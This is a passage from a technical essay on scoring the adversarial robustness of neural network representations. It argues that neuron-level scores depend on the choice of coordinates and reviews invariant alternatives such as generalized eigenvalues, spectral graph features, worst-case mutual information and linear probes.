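Another reason for caution is that the strongest evidence that neurons have clear functions comes from high activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features when they sampled only the highest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled the whole range. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. An average worst-case shift counts every input equally, so about 94% of its weight falls on inputs where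 the neuron starts between those percentiles and its meaning is least clear.

Descriptions also come from ordinary text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to both Goodfire pieces, points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Adversarial inputs are such situations, and a description that fits a neuron on normal text may not fit it under attack.

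Testing whether the neuron basis is special for robustness would require scoring a layer's neurons and the axes of several random rotations of that layer, with the same inputs and budget. In the running example, the standardized shifts are 0.10 and 1.00 before the rotation but 0.14 and 0.15 after it, because each new feature mixes the two old ones. If neurons separate robust from fragile patterns, their scores should likewise be much more spread out than those of random directions. If the two distributions look similar, ranking the neurons gives little information about where the network is fragile.

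The attack that Guo, Lee and colleagues used on the units of a ResNet-50 would work for comparing neurons with random directions, since a weighted sum of activations has a gradient too. But an attack on a neuron's output fails when the neuron is off, because it has no gradient to follow, while a random direction nearly always includes some active neurons that provide one. Neurons would therefore look more robust than they are. Interval certificates would bias the comparison the same way, because they are looser for features that combine many units. It would be safer to attack each neuron's pre-activation, to start the attack on each random direction from many points, and to use certificates only where they are nearly exact for both.

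## Do measures that ignore the choice of coordinates solve the problem?

The readout can undo any invertible linear change of coordinates, including rotations and changes that stretch some directions and mix others. Only a measure of the whole representation can stay the same under all these changes. The simplest such measure is the standardized shift of the most fragile direction.

### The most fragile direction

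Let $r(x)$ be the representation of an input $x$, and suppose it is linear near $x$, so that $r(x+\delta)=r(x)+J\delta$. The matrix $J$, the *Jacobian*, contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the activations on clean data. A direction $u$ defines the feature $u^\top r(x)$. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the worst input change moves this feature by $\epsilon\|J^\top u\|$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{u^\top S u}$, so

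$$\text{standardized shift}(u)=\epsilon\,\frac{\|J^\top u\|}{\sqrt{u^\top S\,u}}.$$

The square of the fraction is $u^\top JJ^\top u$ divided by $u^\top S u$. Its maximum over all directions is the largest number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero $u$ satisfies

$$JJ^\top u=\lambda\,S\,u.$$

Such numbers are the *generalized eigenvalues* of the pair $(JJ^\top,S)$. The largest standardized shift is therefore $\epsilon\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$.

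To see that coordinates don't matter, replace $r$ with $Mr$ for any invertible matrix $M$. Then $J$ becomes $MJ$ and $S$ becomes $MSM^\top$. The old feature $u^\top r$ now has the direction $M^{-\top}u$, and

$$(MJ)(MJ)^\top M^{-\top}u=M\,JJ^\top u=\lambda\,M S u=\lambda\,(MSM^\top)\,M^{-\top}u.$$

Every generalized eigenvalue stays the same, including the largest.

In the running example, the representation is the input itself, so $J$ is the identity matrix. The variances are 1 and 0.01 and the covariance is 0.036, so the generalized eigenvalues are 115.0 and 1.0. At a budget of 0.1, the standardized shift is 1.07 in the most fragile direction and 0.10 in the least fragile. The table compares these shifts with the scores of single axes, including axes from a change of coordinates that is not a rotation.

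| Coordinates | Standardized shifts of the two axes | Largest over all directions |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.10 and 1.00 | 1.07 |
| $z_1$ and $z_2$ (rotated by 45°) | 0.14 and 0.15 | 1.07 |
| $x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$ | 0.10 and 0.14 | 1.07 |

Scoring $z_1$ and $z_2$ separately misses the problem in the rotated coordinates because it ignores their correlation of 0.98. This correlation means that the combination $0.68z_1-0.73z_2$ hardly varies on clean data. Its standard deviation is 0.093, but an attack can move it by 0.1.

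The measure also works without the assumption of linearity. Suppose an input change moves the representation by $\Delta r$. The direction that registers this movement most strongly, in standard deviations, registers

$$\sqrt{\Delta r^\top S^{-1}\Delta r},$$

the *Mahalanobis length* of $\Delta r$. The largest Mahalanobis length over all allowed changes is thus the same measure for a nonlinear representation and any budget. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget there is no eigenvalue formula, even in the linear case, because the worst change is one of the corners of a high-dimensional cube.

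Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, recommends using either quantities that stay the same under any invertible change of coordinates or coordinates chosen by an explicit rule. One such rule is *whitening*, which rescales and mixes the activations until their covariance matrix is the identity. Ordinary length in the whitened coordinates equals Mahalanobis length in the original ones. To show how ordinary lengths and angles can mislead, Cain changed the coordinates of a small CIFAR-10 network's penultimate layer and corrected the readout to match. All predictions stayed the same, but on average about two of an image's ten nearest neighbours, measured by the angle between representations, changed. Whitening does not determine which features to score, because whitened coordinates remain white after any rotation.

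A closely related measure appears in research on vision. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) describes a representation's sensitivity to small image changes by the matrix $J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise in the responses. With $S$ in place of $\Sigma$, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix equals $\lambda_{\max}$. For networks without noise, however, the paper sets $\Sigma$ to the identity, so rescaling a single unit changes the result.

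### Features from a graph of the data

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, construct robust features directly from a dataset, without a trained network. They treat each of $n$ images as a point and connect two points if their distance is at most a threshold $T$. If $v_i$ is the feature's value on image $i$, the graph's *Laplacian* matrix $L$ satisfies

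$$v^\top L v=\sum_{\text{connected } i,j}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

This sum is small when similar images get similar values. The eigenvector of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalue gives every image the same value, so it is robust but useless. Garg and colleagues use the next eigenvector as their feature. It minimizes the sum among features with mean zero and a fixed variance.

They then let an attacker move every image by up to $\epsilon$ and rebuild the graph. Up to a change of sign, the distance between the old and new lists of values is at most

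$$2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}}.$$

Here $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are the second and third smallest eigenvalues, and the signs $+$ and $-$ mark the thresholds $T+2\epsilon$ and $T-2\epsilon$, respectively. Both lists are vectors of length one, so they are never more than $\sqrt2$ apart up to sign. The bound is therefore informative only if the numerator is less than a quarter of the denominator, which is the gap between two eigenvalues.

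With two well-separated clusters of images, the feature takes one value on each cluster, and small movements don't change it. With three equally large clusters and no edges between them, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are both zero, so there is no gap between them. If a small movement then adds one edge between clusters 1 and 2, the second eigenvector takes values proportional to $(1,1,-2)$ on the three clusters. If the new edge instead connects clusters 2 and 3, the values are proportional to $(-2,1,1)$. These two features have a correlation of only $-0.5$, although the datasets differ by a slight movement of a few images.

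The second and third eigenvectors together are much more stable. In both cases they span almost the same plane, which contains every feature that is constant on each cluster and averages zero. A linear classifier can therefore separate the three clusters equally well either way. Garg and colleagues prove a second theorem for this situation, which bounds the movement of $k$ features together, but only after multiplying the old features by some invertible $k\times k$ matrix. The relevant gap is between eigenvalues $k+1$ and $k+2$, so eigenvalues within the set may coincide. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for any single feature.

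The same difficulty affects the most fragile direction of a representation. If a diagonal matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 1.01, adding an error of 0.01 to the off-diagonal entries changes the eigenvalues by less than 1% but turns the eigenvectors by 32 degrees. With eigenvalues of 1 and 2, the same error turns them by only 0.6 degrees. More generally, the Davis–Kahan theorem bounds how far a subspace can move, and the bound is proportional to the error and inversely proportional to the gap between eigenvalues (*Spectral Methods for Data Science*, 2020). Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that a useful bound normally requires a gap about ten times the error, and they derive results for smaller gaps.

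In the running example, the generalized eigenvalues are 115 and 1, so the data determine the fragile direction well. A layer with hundreds of units probably has many eigenvalues close together. The span of its 20 most fragile directions may then be reproducible even if the seventh direction is not.

To test whether their bound predicts robustness, Garg and colleagues trained a small network on attacked images for each of the 45 pairs of digits in MNIST and compared its error under attack with the bound. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed an outlier. They also proved that if a dataset has any feature that is robust at some budget, their method finds one with a guarantee at a sixth of that budget, but the limit on its movement is looser by a factor that depends on the graph. The factor is moderate only if each image has few neighbours and the eigenvalue gap is large. This would usually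 require an extremely large dataset, so they consider the result mainly theoretical.

In another test, a linear classifier on 20 such features did better under large perturbations than a network trained on attacked images. The comparison is unfair to the network because Garg and colleagues made the attacked test images to fool the network and reused them on their classifier. They did this because attacking the graph features directly took too much computation.

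### Information that an attack can destroy

*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another, and no invertible transformation of either variable changes it, linear or not. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, use it to define the *representation vulnerability* of a representation $g$:

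$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)=\sup_{X'}\,\big[\,I(X;g(X))-I(X';g(X'))\,\big].$$

$X$ is a random clean input, and $X'$ is any random input that an attacker can produce by moving each clean input by at most $\epsilon$. The vulnerability is the most information about the input that the representation can lose when $X'$ replaces $X$.

We can compute exactly how much information an attacker can destroy when a representation keeps only the sign of $x_1$ in the running example. On clean data, half the signs are positive, so the sign carries one bit. The attacker destroys information by making the sign more predictable. Moving every input within 0.1 of zero to the positive side makes 54% of the signs positive and destroys 0.004 bits. For the sign of $x_2$, the same strategy makes 83% positive and destroys 0.35 bits.

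A different attack does the most harm to a classifier. It pushes the two classes in opposite directions, after which the sign of $x_2$ is right only 31% of the time. But half the signs are still positive, so the sign still carries one full bit about the attacked input. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless prove that the two kinds of damage are linked for one-bit representations of two normally distributed classes. In that case, low vulnerability guarantees that an attack reduces the best classifier's accuracy only slightly, and high vulnerability rules out such a small reduction.

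For general representations, they prove a limit in one direction. If $K$ classes are equally common, no classifier that uses the representation can have an accuracy under attack above

$$\frac{I_{\text{worst}}+\ln 2}{\ln K},$$

where $I_{\text{worst}}$ is the information left after the worst attack, in natural units (one bit is $\ln 2$). They estimated 1.08 units for the class scores of an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, which gives a limit of 77%. The robust models they tested actually reached about 50%.

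The estimate relies on two searches. A second neural network learns to estimate the mutual information from samples, while PGD changes the images to lower that estimate. A poorly trained network tends to make the estimate too low, and a weak attack leaves it too high, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on vulnerability.

A more basic problem, explained in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), is that for many networks without internal randomness, the true mutual information is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If the inputs are discrete, it is a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. For example, if 10,000 equally likely images all have different representations, the mutual information is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 units. It stays at 9.2 under attack unless the attack makes some representations exactly equal. With that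 value, the limit on accuracy is far above 100%. The theorem is correct, but the 77% depends on an estimate that probably reflects how easily a second network can read the representation. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) had already warned that such estimates reveal more about the estimator and the dataset than about the true value.

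The estimate can still be a useful indicator. Across several CIFAR-10 architectures, Zhu and colleagues found that models with lower estimated vulnerability lost less accuracy under attack. They also trained an encoder, without labels, to keep the estimated worst-case information high. A classifier trained on its output with attacked images correctly classified 31.5% of attacked test images, compared with 15.1% when the encoder was trained to keep ordinary information high. They also estimated the vulnerability of all 128 units in one layer, but like any other single-feature score, a unit's score depends on the choice of features, in this case the units.

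### Features chosen by the training process

*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) uses a theory of very wide networks to choose the features. The *neural tangent kernel* $\Theta(x,x')$ is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on $x$ and on $x'$ with respect to all its weights. In the limit of infinite width and slow training, this kernel stays fixed and determines what the network learns. Tsilivis and Kempe define one feature from each eigenvector of the training images' kernel matrix, and these features add up to the network's full prediction.

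They did this for MNIST and for the cars and aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, then attacked each feature with a single gradient step. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Many useful but non-robust features had smaller eigenvalues, and their gradients looked like noise to a person. Training fits features with large eigenvalues first, so the theory suggests that a network learns robust features before non-robust ones. Keeping only the robust features did not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

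The linear case explains why large eigenvalues belong to robust features. The kernel of a linear model is $x^\top x'$, and with centred data the features are the principal components of the inputs. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, a component with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standardized shift of $\epsilon/\sigma$, so a larger eigenvalue always means a smaller shift. In the running example, the two shifts are 0.10 and 1.07.

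Rotating the penultimate layer does not change these features, but rescaling its units can. The readout weights contribute $r(x)^\top r(x')$ to the kernel. A rotation preserves this dot product, but multiplying one unit by ten and dividing its readout weight by ten gives that unit more influence on the kernel. The infinite-width theory avoids this dependence on scale by fixing how the weights are initialized, but ordinary networks depart from that theory during training. The one-step attack also gives only a lower bound on a feature's fragility.

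### Judging a representation by what a classifier can read from it

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a fixed representation. The accuracy of the best probe doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because its weights can compensate for any invertible linear change. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used probes to question whether non-robust features are generally useful. They followed Ilyas and colleagues' method to build two sets of images, one retaining mainly the features of a robust network and the other mainly those of an ordinary network. They then trained encoders on each set in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of an image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise.

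Li, Wang and colleagues divided each probe's accuracy by the accuracy it reaches when the encoder trains on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio among the four training methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. In the original study, which used labels, the non-robust features had looked nearly as useful as the robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

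However, the supposedly robust images did not make the encoders robust. Under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, probes reached 3.52% accuracy on an encoder trained with labels and 0.23% on one trained by matching altered copies. These figures measure an encoder together with a probe trained on clean data, so a different probe might have done better.

In the running example, the linear readout that is most accurate on clean data classifies 57% of inputs correctly under attack, while $z_1$ alone classifies 74% correctly, almost the best that any linear readout can achieve. Both use the same representation, whose most fragile direction has a shift of 1.07. A fragile direction does no harm to a readout that gives it no weight, so a probe meant to measure how accurate a readout of the representation can be under attack should be trained on attacked inputs.

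### What these measures leave unsolved

None of these changes of coordinates makes the worst input change easier to find. For a deep network, the Jacobian describes only very small changes and does not account for a ReLU that is off but could switch on. PGD can search directly for a large Mahalanobis length, but it has to start from a random point because the gradient of the squared length is zero at the clean image. This search gives only a lower bound on the largest possible movement. A verifier can compute an upper bound by treating whitening as one more linear layer, but interval propagation is likely to give a very loose bound because each whitened coordinate mixes many units.

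*SPADE* (Cheng, Deng and colleagues, 2021) avoids the attack by comparing distances between real images before and after they pass through a network. It builds two graphs that connect each image to its nearest neighbours, one using pixel values and the other using the network's outputs. The largest generalized eigenvalue of the graphs' Laplacians is an upper bound on how much the network stretches distances measured along the graphs. On CIFAR-10, this score fell from 432 for an ordinary network to 79 for one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. The score tracks robustness well in this comparison, but it can't replace a search near each image, because two different photographs are usually much further apart than a perturbation budget allows. It also depends on the number of neighbours, and with fewer than ten it failed to rank the networks correctly on MNIST. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues,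 2025) extends the approach to language models and uses it to find fragile inputs rather than fragile features.

Directions in which activations hardly vary cause a separate problem, because the measure divides by the standard deviation in every direction. A layer may have many such directions that contain mostly noise. With fewer images than units, some directions don't vary at all in the sample. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate units, so in a sample of 1,000 images at least 1,049 independent directions have a measured variance of zero. If an attack can move the activations along any of them, the measure is infinite.

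Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, make a related argument against using such measures to compare networks. They prove that a similarity measure that stays the same under every invertible linear change can't distinguish between representations with at least as many independent directions as examples. They also argue that the scale of a direction carries information, since separately trained networks develop similar large principal components. They prefer measures that ignore rotations and overall scale but not the stretching of individual directions.

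The measure needs many more images than units. Suppose a layer has 512 units, every direction has a true standard deviation of 1, and an attack can move every direction equally far. Random-matrix theory predicts that in 1,000 normally distributed samples, the least variable direction will have a measured standard deviation of about 0.28, which makes the measure about 3.5 times too high. With 50,000 samples, it will be about 11% too high. *Anchoring the Eigengap* (2026) likewise warns that with few samples, the estimated directions mix with directions dominated by noise.

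A common remedy is to keep only the principal components that account for, say, 99% of the variance. In the running example, the first component accounts for 99.1%, so this rule would discard the fragile direction and lower the measure from 1.07 to 0.10. The result would also depend on the choice of coordinates again, because stretching $x_2$ tenfold would make the rule keep it. It is safer to choose the most fragile direction on one set of images and measure its shift and standard deviation on another. This removes the selection bias, although the chosen direction may not be the most fragile one overall.

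The measure also doesn't use labels, so the direction with the highest value can be one that predicts nothing and that the readout does not use. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) compared movement with accuracy in 48 small MNIST networks. It measured how far single-step attacks moved each image's representation in a three-dimensional map, relative to the typical distance between clean images. Among the networks trained on attacked images, one group lost the least accuracy under the attack used in its own training, but its representations moved the most at the three largest attack budgets.

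That reversal is partly due to unequal tests, since the attack on this group was much weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) used to train another group. When FGSM attacked all the networks at the largest budget, movement and lost accuracy gave the same order:

| Networks trained on | Movement | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.414 | 0.856 |
| The weaker attack | 0.300 | 0.721 |
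| FGSM | 0.206 | 0.326 |

The two measures are still not interchangeable. Training on the weaker attack reduced movement 55% as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only 25% as much.

We can add usefulness without giving up independence from coordinates. Let $m=\mathbb{E}[y\,r(x)]$, with $r$ centred to have mean zero. For a locally linear representation with the same Jacobian everywhere, the highest robust usefulness of any direction is

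$$\max_u\;\frac{u^\top m-\epsilon\|J^\top u\|}{\sqrt{u^\top S u}}.$$

In the running example, this value is 0.51 in every coordinate system. Together with the maximum shift of 1.07, it shows that the representation contains both a robustly useful direction and a very fragile one, but not whether any particular unit is responsible for either.

### Directions fixed by their function

A compromise is to score a few directions that we can define without reference to the axes. The clearest example is the difference between two class scores. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the readout weights of classes $a$ and $b$, then $(w_a-w_b)^\top r(x)$ is the same function of the input in every coordinate system. We can call it "cat score minus dog score", for example, and other researchers can reproduce its robust usefulness. In the running example, the best clean readout $x_1+10x_2$ has a usefulness of 0.73 and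 a robust usefulness of 0.12.

Projecting a representation onto the line between two class means gives a feature that depends on the coordinates, although this line looks like an equally natural choice. Suppose the class means are $\pm(0.6,0.06)$ in coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. The projection then gives the feature $x_1+0.1x_2$, up to scale. If we store $10x_2$ instead of $x_2$, the means become $\pm(0.6,0.6)$ and the projection gives $x_1+10x_2$. The robust usefulness is 0.50 for the first feature and 0.12 for the second.

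*Fisher's linear discriminant* avoids this by using the direction $S^{-1}m$ instead of $m$, which gives $x_1+10x_2$ in both cases. In the input space, the line between the class means does have a fixed meaning, because the attacker's norm fixes the coordinates. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for two normally distributed classes, adversarial training can turn the classifier's gradient towards this line. They attribute the vulnerability of ordinarily trained classifiers to a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data.

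A probe trained on labels for a concept such as fur or wheels can define further directions. The probe has to train without the usual penalty on large weights, since the size of a weight depends on the scale of its unit. A different set of labelled images may give a different direction, particularly if several directions predict the concept almost equally well.

There are few directions of this kind. Ten classes give 45 differences between class scores, all of which are linear combinations of nine. A low robustness score for one of these differences shows that a decision is fragile, but not which internal pattern makes it fragile. It can help to look at the worst input change instead, because the meaning of a pixel doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the representation. For the readout $x_1+10x_2$, the worst change of length 0.1 moves $x_1$ by 0.01 and $x_2$ by almost 0.1, which points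 to $x_2$ as the main source of the fragility even if the network stores only $z_1$ and $z_2$.
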